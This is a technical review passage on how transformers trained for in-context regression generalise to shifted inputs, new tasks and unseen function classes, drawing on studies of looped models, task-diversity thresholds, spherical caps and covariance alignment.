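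Without the restriction on the layers, each layer can triple the degree of the polynomial. The number of layers needed then grows only logarithmically with that ratio, and a method based on Newton's iteration for inverting a matrix achieves this. Every such model still fails at some scale, but the range of scales it can handle may grow exponentially with depth.

### Perfect in training, wrong nearby

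These limits apply whatever weights the model has. Gatmiry and colleagues' other counterexample concerns a model with zero training loss. For example, a model might have four restricted layers and single-number inputs whose mean square in training is always 1, 1.5, 2 or 20, each equally often. As in their analysis, the weights are scaled so that the outputs always have variance 1. The model can reach zero loss if each layer handles one of these values, with step sizes of 1/1, 1/1.5, 1/2 and 1/20.

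For a prompt with a mean square of 10, the remaining error is

$$(1-10)\left(1-\tfrac{10}{1.5}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{10}{2}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{10}{20}\right)=-102$$

times the correct output, so the normalised error is 10,404. The layers that suit small inputs each multiply the error by at least four in absolute value, and the last layer only halves it.

Now suppose one test prompt in 10,000 has a mean square of 10 instead of 2, and the rest are as in training. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of mean squares is 8/10,000, or 0.0008. Yet the average normalised error rises from 0 to 1.04, slightly more than the error from always answering zero.

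The general theorem extends this to any number of layers and dimensions. Each additional layer that suits small inputs multiplies the squared error on unfamiliar prompts by at least nine, so the fraction of these prompts needed to cause a given average error shrinks exponentially with depth.

The example depends on unusual training data, with only as many different covariances as the model has layers and a wide gap between them. A better optimiser would not reduce the error on such data, because in the single-number case every model of this form with zero loss makes the same predictions. More varied training data would help, because if the mean squares covered the whole interval from 1 to 20, an error of 10,404 at 10 would raise the training loss.

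### What is left of the guarantees

The two sets of results are compatible. A polynomial also has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded region, so a guarantee of the same type holds for Gatmiry and colleagues' models. In the example, the error rises by about 1 over a distance of 0.0008, so the constant would have to be at least 1,300. Liu and colleagues measure distance between the data instead of between mean squares, so the constants are not directly comparable. A constant that grows exponentially with depth can also be large enough to allow for the deeper counterexamples.

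The constant that Liu and colleagues derive for softmax transformers does grow this way. It comes from multiplying a factor for each layer,

$$(1+L_g)(1+2L_A),$$

where $L_g$ and $L_A$ are the Lipschitz constants of the layer's feed-forward network and its attention. If both are 1, the factor is 6, and 12 layers give a constant of about two billion.

For a fixed model, the guarantee rules out a sudden jump in error at an arbitrarily small shift, but error could still rise so steeply that it looks like a jump in practice. The product is only an upper limit, and a trained model may be far less sensitive. Deeper models did better in Naim, Fouilhé and Asher's experiments on tripled coefficients, and final layer normalisation keeps a GPT-type model's predictions from growing without limit as a polynomial's can.

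### Repeating one layer

A looped transformer applies the same layer or small group of layers many times. In the restricted linear model, this makes all the step sizes equal, and the remaining error after $L$ loops is $(1-av)^L$. Each loop reduces the error if $v$ is between 0 and $2/a$, and increases it if $v$ is larger.

Gatmiry and colleagues prove that such a model is robust if its training data are "right-spread-out", meaning that for every direction in the input space, a minimum share of training prompts have a variance in that direction close to the largest allowed value, $\beta$. A step size much above $2/\beta$ would cause enormous errors on these prompts, so minimising the training loss rules it out. The remaining step sizes also reduce the error at every smaller variance. The theorem therefore covers any test distribution whose variances stay between the smallest allowed value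 and slightly below $\beta$, even if the variances in between never occurred in training. The error in this range approaches zero as the number of loops increases.

The training data in the four-layer example meet this condition, because a quarter of the prompts have the largest mean square. Without looping, one layer can cancel the error on those prompts, so the other layers can use steps that are far too large for those prompts. With looping, a single step size has to suit all the prompts. Four loops work best with a step of about 0.085, which gives a poor average training error of 0.28, but the error at a mean square of 10 is below one in a million. With 40 loops and a step of 2/21, the normalised error is at most 0.0003 at every value from 1 to 20.

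This protection ends soon after the largest training value. At a mean square of 40, the same 40-loop model has a normalised error of about $10^{36}$. More loops reduce the error inside the training range and increase it outside. Looping also needs more computation. In the restricted model, the number of loops needed grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance, while the number of separate layers needed grows only with the square root of that ratio.

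### Looped models in experiments

Gatmiry and colleagues tested the theory on restricted linear models with 10-dimensional inputs. They trained the models on two, five or nine input variances spread between 1 and 8, then tested them at variances up to 0.5 away from these. Looped models were more robust than models with separate layers in every case, especially with two training variances. The test variances were almost entirely within the training range, where the theorem predicts an advantage.

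An earlier paper from the same group, *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024), trained looped models on inputs with variance 1 in every direction and tested them on other covariances. The error was higher than on ordinary prompts but still small. Models trained with two or five loops kept improving when run for more loops at test time, on both familiar and shifted inputs. The formula predicts this as long as the new variances stay below $2/a$.

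Results for softmax transformers are more mixed. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) repeated Garg and colleagues' 20-dimensional experiment with a single GPT-2-type layer applied 20 times, adding the original prompt back in before each loop. The looped model was about as accurate on ordinary prompts as the unlooped one, with 0.79 million parameters instead of 9.48 million.

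The looped model did better than the standard 12-layer transformer on inputs with a skewed covariance, but worse when the inputs were scaled up by a factor of three. When they were scaled up by a factor of two, it performed about as well as a standard four-layer transformer. Yang and colleagues attribute both the better and the worse results to a bias toward simpler solutions. Gatmiry and colleagues cite this work as evidence that looped models are more robust, but the scaling results suggest the opposite.

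The failure on tripled inputs is consistent with the robustness theorem, because tripling raises the variance from 1 to 9, far outside the training range. But the linear theory cannot explain why the looped model did well on the skewed inputs. Yang and colleagues followed Garg and colleagues' version of that test, in which the largest variance is about 12.5, so a linear loop trained on ordinary prompts should fail there too. Softmax or layer normalisation may account for the difference.

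Yang and colleagues found that extra layers made standard softmax transformers more accurate on skewed inputs, on inputs confined to a subspace, and on queries from a different orthant than the demonstrations. The looped model matched or beat a 20-layer transformer on some of these tests. These models therefore did not become more fragile with depth, unlike those in Gatmiry and colleagues' counterexample.

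Some theory now includes layer normalisation. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) studies looped models that find the directions in which data vary most. It proves that models trained with and without normalisation perform differently when looped at test time, including on data from a new distribution. The proof requires every data vector to have length 1, so it does not apply to changes of scale, where Yang and colleagues' looped model did worse than the standard transformer.

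## New tasks of a familiar kind

The guarantees in the previous section depend on how far the test tasks are from the training tasks. Task diversity, meaning how many different tasks the training prompts contained and how widely those tasks were spread, is often more useful to know. In the experiments below, the test tasks come from the function class used in training, usually linear functions. Their weights are of ordinary size, so the failures have a different cause from the collapse on scaled tasks.

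### A threshold number of tasks

Garg and colleagues drew a new weight vector for nearly every training prompt. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead drew a fixed list of $M$ vectors from a Gaussian distribution and reused them throughout training, with new inputs and noise in every prompt. The tasks had 8 dimensions, the noise had variance 0.25, and each prompt contained 16 input-output pairs. The main model was an 8-layer GPT-2-style transformer, which they then tested on new vectors from the same Gaussian.

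They compared the model with two estimators. The first is the best possible if the $M$ vectors $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$ are the only tasks that can occur. It averages the vectors on the list, giving more weight to those that fit the demonstrations well:

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_i e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}\,w^{(i)}}{\sum_i e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}},\qquad S_i=\sum_j\left(y_j-x_j^\top w^{(i)}\right)^2 .$$

The first estimator is Bayesian, with a prior that contains only the training tasks. The second is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$, which is optimal if the task can be any vector drawn from the Gaussian.

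The two estimators can differ greatly on a new task. Suppose the list contains only the slopes −1 and 1, the true slope is 0.2, and every demonstration happens to be (1, 0.2). After one demonstration, the list estimator gives a slope of 0.66 and ridge regression gives 0.16. After ten, ridge regression gives 0.195, but the list estimator gives almost exactly 1. A slope of 1 fits each demonstration slightly better than −1 does, so the extra demonstrations move the list estimate toward 1 and further from the true slope.

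The list estimator has the lowest possible training loss, since every training task is on the list. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's error closely followed that of the list estimator, so the transformer was accurate on old tasks and poor on new ones. With longer lists, it moved towards ridge regression and did far better than the list estimator on new tasks, but its training loss was above the minimum.

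Raventós and colleagues then kept the list of tasks fixed and increased the number of training prompts. With up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, the extra prompts brought the model closer to the list estimator, but with $2^{15}$ or more, they brought it closer to ridge regression, on new tasks as well as old ones. The threshold was the same whether the extra prompts came from larger batches or from longer training.

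Raventós and colleagues also tested tasks partway between two training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the model did no better on these than the list estimator. With 1,024 it did better than the list estimator but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression. The transformer also had a lower error than an estimator that replaced every vector on the list with a Gaussian of the best possible width, so a smoothed version of the list cannot explain its success.

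The threshold rose to about $2^{15}$ tasks in 16 dimensions and $2^{16}$ in 32, or roughly 2,000 tasks per dimension. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of vectors needed to cover a sphere evenly, which grows exponentially with dimension. For a small 4-layer model, the threshold lay between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$, and making the model deeper or wider raised it. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

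A model can be useful well below its threshold. Garg and colleagues' variant with 10,000 training tasks was nearly as accurate as their original model, although at 2,000 tasks per dimension the threshold for 20 dimensions would be about 40,000. The threshold is the number of tasks at which the effect of further training reverses. Below it, the small models first approached ridge regression and later moved away. With up to about 1,000 tasks, the time of closest approach grew in proportion to $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so doubling $M$ delayed it by about 40 per cent. With more tasks, the models were still approaching ridge regression after 2 million steps, when this pattern predicts they would already have begun to move away. Raventós and colleagues therefore argue that the threshold is more than a sign of insufficient training.

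*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes a theory of this transition based on kernel regression, which fits data using fixed features. According to the theory, the number of training tasks matters less than how closely their distribution resembles a Gaussian. A finite list of tasks always differs from a Gaussian in some higher-order statistics, such as averages of products of several weights, and these differences help a model memorise the list. Removing such statistics from the training tasks without changing the number of tasks substantially delayed memorisation in transformers. The theory also accounts for models that learn the general solution first and lose it later. It leaves open whether models above the threshold would also memorise if trained for long enough.

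### Training on part of a sphere

Raventós and colleagues sampled their lists at random from the whole task space, while the experiments in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* left out an entire region. All weight vectors had length 1, so in the main experiment they lay on a sphere in 10 dimensions. The training tasks came from a cap containing every vector within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed vector $v$, the pole. The cap is half the sphere when $\phi=90°$ and the whole sphere when $\phi=180°$.

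The researchers trained 12 transformers, with $\phi$ rising from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. They tested each on bands 5° wide at increasing angles $\delta$ from the pole. The prompts contained 50 noiseless input-output pairs, so least squares would solve every task exactly.

When $\phi$ was below about 120°, the error was low inside the cap and rose outside it. Above about 120°, the error was low and nearly the same in every band, even near the opposite pole. With noise of variance 0.25, this switch from a specialised to a general solution occurred at about 135°. The switch stayed near 120° for models with 2, 3 and 10 layers, and for tasks with as few as 3 dimensions.

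In 10 dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94 per cent of the sphere, because most vectors on the sphere are nearly at right angles to any given pole. A 135° cap covers more than 99 per cent. These models therefore extrapolated to a region that was distant but small. In 3 dimensions, however, a 120° cap covers only 75 per cent. The switch came at about the same angle in both cases, so the share of the sphere covered does not determine where it happens.

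Other kinds of task showed a similar switch. It came at about 135° when the model had to classify inputs instead of predicting numbers. When the tasks were small neural networks, it came at about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers drew the networks' weights. (Restricting the inputs to a cap instead of the tasks gave a noisier switch, near 105°.)

### Why the ideal predictor fails outside the cap

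The Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest possible error on the training distribution, cannot extrapolate in this way. Let $p(w)$ be the density of the training tasks. The optimal estimate after $k$ demonstrations is

$$\hat w=\frac{\int w\,p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{k}p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\,dw}{\int p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{k}p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\,dw}.$$

This is the list estimator with an integral over the cap in place of a sum over the list. Vectors outside the cap have $p(w)=0$, so they get zero weight whatever the evidence. The estimate is an average of vectors in the cap, so its component along $v$ cannot fall below $\cos\phi$, even when the true vector is near the opposite pole and its component is close to −1.

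If there are many demonstrations and only a little noise, nearly all the weight goes to the vector in the cap that is closest to the true task. (With no noise at all, no vector in the cap fits, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.) For a task at angle $\delta$ outside the cap, the closest vector is at an angle of $\delta-\phi$ from it, which gives a normalised error of

$$\lVert\hat w-w\rVert^2=2-2\cos(\delta-\phi).$$

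At $\delta=175°$, this is 3.3 for a 45° cap, 1.8 for a 90° cap and 0.85 for a 120° cap. The ideal predictor for a 120° cap would therefore do barely better than always answering zero, whereas the trained transformer was accurate in this region. Even transformers trained on caps of 45° or more did better there than the ideal predictor, although they had not yet reached the general solution.

A transformer can therefore generalise outside the cap only by departing from the optimal solution to its training problem, as the models above Raventós and colleagues' threshold also did. This limits what Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's results can explain, since their theorem describes a perfectly trained model and these models are useful on new tasks because their training is imperfect.

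The specialised solution does better on familiar tasks, especially when the prompt is short. For a 15° cap, using $v$ itself as the estimate gives a normalised error of at most 0.07 before any demonstrations. Least squares starts with an error of 1 and still has an error of 0.5 after five demonstrations. In the experiments, models trained on narrow caps did better than least squares on short prompts from their own cap. Early in training, they used only the component of each input along $v$, and they learned to use the other directions later.

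The advantage disappeared with long prompts. The model trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares even on familiar tasks, so it had not learned to determine the weights precisely. Models trained on wide caps performed much like least squares at all prompt lengths, except that their error did not fall to exactly zero after ten demonstrations.

### Number and spread together

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* uses 480 more models to separate the two aspects of diversity. Four models were trained for each combination of the 12 cap angles and 10 list lengths, which range from 4 to 2,048 tasks. The paper reports their error on new tasks near the pole, which always lie inside the cap, and on new tasks at 175°.

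They counted an error as low if it was below 1 per cent of the largest possible squared difference between two weight vectors. Inside the cap, this maximum depends on $\phi$. On the whole sphere it is 4, so the cut-off at 175° is a normalised error of 0.04. The models fell into three groups:

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks near the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Few | High error | High error |
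| Many, from a narrow cap | Low error | High error |
| Many, from a wide cap | Low error | Low error |

The boundary of the last group is diagonal, so a narrower cap can be enough if it contains more tasks, at least over part of the range. A wide cap with few tasks fails because the tasks are too sparse. Increasing the number of tasks in a very narrow cap never produced the general solution in these experiments.

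The general solution appeared with 2,048 tasks or fewer, far below Raventós and colleagues' threshold of about 16,000 in a similar number of dimensions, but the two figures measure different things. The lower figure is the number of tasks needed for a low error on long, noiseless prompts after training on about 7 million prompts. Raventós and colleagues' threshold is the number of tasks at which extra training begins to help on new tasks, in runs of at least 128 million noisy prompts.

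### Alignment between training and test tasks

No exact theory explains the switch in a full transformer, but *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives the error of a single layer of linear attention. The weight vectors are Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance matrix $C_{\text{train}}$ in training and $C_{\text{test}}$ in testing. The inputs vary equally in all directions. The theory becomes exact as the dimension $d$ grows, if the prompt length and the number of training tasks grow in proportion to $d$ and the number of training prompts grows in proportion to $d^2$.

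The error has two parts. One depends on the test tasks only through their average variance. The other, the misalignment error, also depends on the directions in which they vary:

$$e_{\text{misalign}}=\frac1d\operatorname{tr}\left(C_{\text{test}}\,K\right).$$

The matrix $K$ depends only on the training setup. Its general formula is complicated, but with unlimited training tasks and training prompts it reduces to

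$$K=s^2\left(C_{\text{train}}+sI\right)^{-2},\qquad s=\frac{\rho+c_{\text{train}}}{\alpha},$$

where $\rho$ is the noise variance, $c_{\text{train}}$ is the average variance of the training weights, and $\alpha$ is the number of demonstrations per dimension in training. In a direction where the training weights had variance $c$, the layer recovers a fraction $c/(c+s)$ of the true weight and misses the rest, $s/(c+s)$. The matrix $K$ contains the squares of the missing fractions. A layer therefore largely ignores any direction in which its training tasks varied little.

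For a two-dimensional example, suppose the training weights have variances of 1.8 and 0.2, there is no noise, and $\alpha=2$. Then $s=0.5$, and

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}(0.5/2.3)^2&0\\0&(0.5/0.7)^2\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.047&0\\0&0.51\end{pmatrix}.$$

Strictly, each of the two directions stands for half of a very large number of directions. The table gives the normalised error on four kinds of test task. For comparison, the last column gives the error of a layer whose training weights had variance 1 in both directions.

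| Variances of the test weights | Misalignment error | Total error | Total error after even training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 1.8 and 0.2 (as in training) | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 and 1.8 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.33 |

Uneven training helps if the test tasks are uneven in the same way and hurts if they are not. Rotating the test covariance by 45° gives the same error as in the third row, and rotating it by 90° gives the error in the fourth. The error rises smoothly in between. It is lowest on tasks that vary only in the direction of greatest training variance, rather than on the training distribution. Letey and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the number of training prompts exceeds $d^2$.

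Even with unlimited demonstrations at test time, the total error in each row falls only to the misalignment error, because $s$ depends on the length of the training prompts.

Letey and colleagues also found that a longer list of training tasks can reduce or increase the error, depending on the task being tested. In one example, the variance of the training weights falls evenly from the first direction to the last, and the layer trains on a limited number of prompts. By their formula, going from very few tasks to an unlimited number cuts the error on tasks along the strongest direction from about 1.0 to 0.33. It raises the error on tasks along the weakest direction from about 1.0 to 1.4, which is worse than always answering zero.

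The reason is that a layer trained on very few tasks predicts close to zero for most new ones. With more tasks, it learns to estimate the weights in the strong directions from the demonstrations. If the true weights lie in a weak direction, its estimates in the strong directions are mostly sampling noise, which it adds to its prediction.

For the same reason, training on the test distribution is not always best. When there are few training tasks, the error can be lower if the training variance is more concentrated in the strong directions than the test variance. The layer then learns a few important directions well instead of many poorly. This advantage shrinks as the number of training tasks grows, and too much concentration is harmful.

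To see whether the measure applies beyond linear attention, Letey and colleagues trained a two-layer softmax transformer on 20-dimensional tasks and tested it with many different covariances. Across the test sets, the misalignment error had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the transformer's error. A much simpler measure, the trace of $C_{\text{test}}C_{\text{train}}^{-1}$, reached 0.96, so most of the predictive power comes from comparing the variances direction by direction. All the test covariances had the same principal directions as the training covariance, so the experiment did not test rotations.

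### Subspaces and the angles between them

If the training weights have no variance in some direction, the corresponding entry of $K$ is $s^2/s^2=1$ regardless of prompt length, so the layer misses that part of the task completely. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, studied this extreme case, in which the training tasks fill only some subspaces of the task space.

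They took two $r$-dimensional subspaces at right angles to each other, with orthonormal bases $U_1$ and $U_2$. The test tasks came from a third subspace, which lies between them at an angle $\theta$ from the first:

$$U_{\text{test}}=U_1\cos\theta+U_2\sin\theta .$$

A linear layer trained on tasks from both subspaces can provably solve test tasks at every angle, given long enough prompts, even though tasks between the subspaces have zero probability in training. If the layer trains only on the first subspace, its squared error above the noise approaches $r\sin^2\theta$, a normalised error of $\sin^2\theta$, which is 0.25 at 30°, 0.5 at 45° and 1 at 90°.

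Both results follow from what the trained layer computes when prompts are long:

$$\hat y\approx x_{\text{query}}^\top P\,w,$$

where $P$ projects the weight vector onto the span of the training tasks. In the earlier example, where every training task was a multiple of (1, 0, 0) or of (0, 1, 0), the task (1, 1, 0) comes through unchanged. The task (1, 0, 1) becomes (1, 0, 0), so the layer loses half of its squared length and has a normalised error of 0.5.

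The theorem also gives a sufficient prompt length. To keep the error above the noise below $\delta_0$, training prompts need more than

$$\left(2(r+\sigma^2)+1\right)\left(\frac r{\delta_0}-1\right)$$

demonstrations, and test prompts must be at least as long. With noiseless tasks and $r=5$, this is about 210 demonstrations for a normalised error of 0.05 and about 1,090 for an error of 0.01. Least squares would need only as many demonstrations as there are dimensions, 20 in the experiments.

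The gap between the two subspaces makes no difference to a linear layer. Its trained weights depend on the tasks only through their overall covariance, and two subspaces used equally often have the same covariance, up to scale, as a single Gaussian spread over their whole span.

When Kwon and colleagues trained a full transformer, a 6-layer GPT-2-type model, on both subspaces, its error also fell almost to zero at every angle as prompts grew longer. The model could have learned instead to identify which subspace a prompt comes from. It would then have needed only about half as many demonstrations to solve a familiar task, but would have had no solution for tasks in between. They saw the same pattern with curves. A model trained on multiples of $\cos\pi x$, $\cos2\pi x$ and $\cos3\pi x$, each shown separately, handled mixtures of all three, while one trained only on multiples of $\cos\pi x$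 got worse as other components entered the mixture.

In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon and colleagues tested tasks at an angle $\theta$ to the combined span of both subspaces. The normalised error was again $\sin^2\theta$ for the linear layer, and the GPT-2-type model's error settled at the same values. They call this a fundamental limitation of in-context learning, but that claim is too strong. Least squares solves these tasks exactly after 20 noiseless demonstrations. The Bayes-optimal predictor would too, because the training tasks had a tiny variance in every direction outside the span. Tasks that lie mainly in those directions are so rare in training that failing on them adds almost nothing to a model's training loss.

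### Where the accounts agree and differ

The studies all find that training on many tasks is not enough if those tasks cover too little of the task space, but they differ on what counts as covering it.

| Study | Model | Training tasks | When new tasks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | 8-layer transformer | Fixed list from a Gaussian, 8 dimensions, noisy outputs | The list has more than about 16,000 tasks |
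| *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* | 10-layer transformer | Cap of a sphere, 10 dimensions | The cap's half-angle is at least about 120°, or 135° with noise |
| Letey and colleagues | One linear layer | Gaussian with any covariance | Training weights varied enough in the directions that matter at test time |
| Kwon and colleagues | One linear layer and a 6-layer transformer | Two 5-dimensional subspaces, 20 dimensions | The new tasks lie in the span of the training tasks |

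The linear theories do not explain the switch at 120°. Even a 15° cap spans the whole ten-dimensional space, so the projection result would allow success everywhere. With prompts of limited length, a linear layer trained on that cap would have trouble with tasks at right angles to the pole, because the training weights varied little in those directions. But it would do as well near the opposite pole as near the pole itself, because reversing the sign of every demonstrated output reverses the sign of its prediction. The transformers trained on narrow caps, however, failed near the opposite pole.

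The difference probably arises because the vectors in a narrow cap all point roughly the same way, and a full transformer can learn this direction and use it in its predictions. In the settings of Letey and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues, a weight vector and its opposite are equally likely, so there is no preferred direction to learn. Their results may therefore describe full transformers well when training tasks have this symmetry, and poorly otherwise.

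Letey and colleagues' theory also has a much lower threshold in the number of tasks. With very long prompts and many training prompts, the error changes sharply once the number of training tasks reaches the number of directions in which the training weights vary. In 8 dimensions this would be 8 tasks, compared with about 16,000 for Raventós and colleagues' transformer. A linear layer cannot store individual tasks, so adding more helps it little once the list spans the space. A transformer can store a list, and it takes many more tasks before further training stops favouring memorisation. Both thresholds grow roughly in proportion to the dimension.

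In these studies, abrupt changes come from varying the training tasks. For a fixed linear layer, the error rises smoothly as the test tasks turn away from the span of the training tasks, from 0.03 at 10° to 0.12 at 20° and 0.25 at 30°. By the definitions given earlier, this rise is too gradual to be a collapse, but the degradation is not graceful either, because the error is far above that of least squares, which stays at zero.

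The projection result also helps to interpret the failure that Hill, Eyre and Creager reported for test tasks at right angles to all the training tasks. Such a test task has no component in the span of the training tasks, so its projection onto that span is zero. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* suggests instead that the failure comes from low similarity between the tasks, measured by the inner product of their weight vectors. But a 120° cap also contains many vectors at right angles to its pole, and models trained on it handle tasks throughout the sphere.

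## Tasks of a kind never seen in training

In studies such as *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, the new tasks still came from the function class used in training. A harder test takes the demonstrations from a class absent from training, such as quadratic functions for a model trained only on linear ones. Transformers mostly fail this test, often by giving answers that would suit a class seen in training.

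### Choosing among familiar classes

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on mixtures of two function classes. Their model was the same size as Garg and colleagues', and it saw about a billion prompts. For each prompt, a program picked one of the two classes with fixed probabilities and drew a task from it. The classes were:

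- dense linear functions of 20 variables, where every weight is non-zero
- sparse linear functions, where only two of the 20 weights are non-zero
- two-layer neural networks with 100 hidden units
- waves of one variable, $\beta\cos(2\pi\omega x)$, with an average frequency $\omega$ of 1.

A model trained on an even mix of dense and sparse functions was about as accurate on each class as a model trained on that class alone. This held at every prompt length, and the small gaps in error closed as the prompt grew. The two classes call for different methods, so the mixed model has to infer from the demonstrations which one applies. After 16 demonstrations, least squares has a normalised error of 0.2 on both classes, while a method that assumes only two non-zero weights can usually find them if the function is sparse. Mixing dense linear functions with neural networks gave the same result.

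Yadlowsky and colleagues then varied the number of non-zero weights. With very few or very many, the mixed model's predictions were almost identical to those of one specialist. With about four, they lay somewhere in between. The best possible predictor for a mixture also blends, since it averages the classes' predictions according to how probable each class is:

$$\hat y=\sum_c p(c\mid\text{demonstrations})\;\hat y_c .$$

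Here $\hat y_c$ is the best prediction if the task is known to come from class $c$. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* proves a related result for single tasks. Under regularity conditions, the probability concentrates around the true task as demonstrations accumulate, at a rate that depends on the training distribution.

### Sums of familiar functions

To test whether this blending means a model can combine the classes it knows, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained one on straight lines and waves, then gave it demonstrations from a weighted sum of a line and a wave. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated, but when both parts mattered, they were erratic and did not follow the demonstrations. A model trained only on lines produced roughly the line of best fit.

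The formula helps explain the failure. A sum of a line and a wave belongs to neither class, so after noiseless training neither class could have produced the demonstrations. The class probabilities become zero divided by zero, as they did for tasks outside the cap in the previous section, and the training loss does not determine what the model should predict.

Even one kind of sum in the training data can change this. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one model on multiples of five single waves: $\sin x$, $\cos x$, $\sin 2x$, $\cos 2x$ and $\sin 3x$. For a second model, they replaced $\sin 3x$ with weighted sums of $\sin x$ and $\sin 2x$. The table gives squared errors after 31 to 40 demonstrations.

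| Test function | Single waves only | One kind of sum in training | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single waves (average) | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 0.042 |
| $\sin x$ and $\sin 2x$ | 0.039 | 0.0001 | 0.098 |
| $\sin x$ and $\cos 2x$ | 0.061 | 0.0002 | 0.095 |
| $\cos x$ and $\sin 2x$ | 0.047 | 0.005 | 0.101 |
| All four waves | 0.184 | 0.0007 | 0.359 |

The only combination in the second model's training data was $\sin x$ with $\sin 2x$, yet the model was accurate on the sum of all four waves. It seems to have learned something about adding waves that applies to other pairs. Products were harder. Including one kind of product in training lowered the average error on products after ten or fewer demonstrations from 0.032 to 0.025, and including four kinds lowered it to 0.013.

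The first model's failure is hard to reconcile with Kwon and colleagues' finding that a transformer trained on three separate cosines handled mixtures of all three. Both groups used GPT-2-type models and simple waves, so the outcome must depend on some detail of the training, but it is unclear which one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-3 on function fitting, so LLaMA-3 had not gained the missing ability from its huge training text. In their tests on translation and calling software tools, training on combined tasks helped with new tasks and sometimes with the simple ones too.

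### The nearest familiar function

In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Qixun Wang and colleagues propose that, in general, a model given demonstrations of an unfamiliar function finds the function in its training classes that best fits them and uses it to answer the query.

A small example shows what this would mean. Suppose a learner can only fit lines through the origin, and the demonstrations come from $y=x^2$, with inputs from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best slope is

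$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x\cdot x^2]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^3]}{1}=0,$$

because the positive and negative inputs pull the line in opposite directions. The best line is therefore flat, and its normalised error is 1. With $k$ demonstrations, least squares does even worse, since chance differences between the inputs tilt the line. Its normalised error is

$$1+\frac{5k}{(k+2)(k+4)},$$

which is 1.30 after ten demonstrations, 1.05 after 100 and 1.005 after 1,000. More demonstrations remove the second term but never the 1.

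The remaining error depends heavily on the inputs. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best slope is 3/4 and the normalised error is only 1/16, because a parabola looks fairly straight over that range. A learner that can fit only lines could then appear to have learned quadratics.

The single layer of linear attention discussed earlier is confined in this way because its prediction is always a linear function of the query. A full transformer's design does not impose this restriction, so experiments are needed to determine whether it behaves the same way.

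Wang and colleagues tested each of the three transformers mentioned earlier (one trained on linear functions, one on weighted sums of squares and one on two-layer networks) on all three classes, with 20-dimensional Gaussian inputs. For comparison, they used gradient descent to fit an ordinary model from the transformer's training class to the same demonstrations. As the prompts grew longer, the transformer's error approached that of the fitted model, even on classes the transformer wasn't trained on.

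By itself, this agreement is weak evidence when the model trained on linear functions is tested on sums of squares, or the reverse. As in the example, the best fit is then zero everywhere, so a model that always predicted zero would have the same error. The errors with fewer demonstrations are more informative. When tested on a new class, both models had a peak in error at exactly 20 demonstrations, as least squares does, whereas a model that always predicted zero would show no peak. Least squares peaks there because, with 20 demonstrations and 20 weights, it can fit every output exactly even if the function has the wrong form, but doing so often takes enormous weights.

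Wang and colleagues call this peak unique to linear regression, but neural networks can also show one. They also compare errors rather than predictions, and two methods can have the same average error while giving different answers. Their account does not cover every result. The erratic predictions on sums of lines and waves were neither the best line nor the best wave, and the model that had seen one kind of sum went well beyond its training classes.

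Training on more linear functions did not improve performance on sums of squares or neural networks, even when the number of different functions reached a million, far above Raventós and colleagues' threshold.

### How the demonstrations select a training task

Wang and colleagues trained a model on all three classes together and compared it with models trained on a single class. On four new kinds of function, the mixed model did about as well as the best single-class model, which was always the one trained on neural networks. One of the new kinds was a linear function plus a sum of squares. The mixed model's training had included both components, but this gave it no clear advantage.

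Wang and colleagues explain the selection with a theorem about a simpler case. The training tasks form several groups of linear functions. Group $m$ has weight vectors scattered around a centre $w_m$ with variance $\sigma_w^2$, and inputs scattered around a centre of its own. The ideal predictor averages the groups' answers, and a formula from earlier work by Lin and Lee gives the ratio between the weights of two groups $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

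$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta}=\frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\,e^{\Psi_\mu+\Psi_w}.$$

The fraction on the right is the ratio of the groups' shares in training. $\Psi_\mu$ favours the group whose typical inputs are closer to those in the prompt. The new theorem states that $\Psi_w$ favours the group whose central function has the lower error on the demonstrations.

The theorem's assumptions are almost impossible to meet, although the paper calls them mild. One requires the matrix $x_ix_i^\top$ of every demonstration to have no eigenvalue below 1, but this matrix always has an eigenvalue of 0 when inputs have two or more dimensions. Another requires the average of these matrices to equal the identity. Together, these two assumptions restrict the theorem to one-dimensional inputs equal to 1 or −1.

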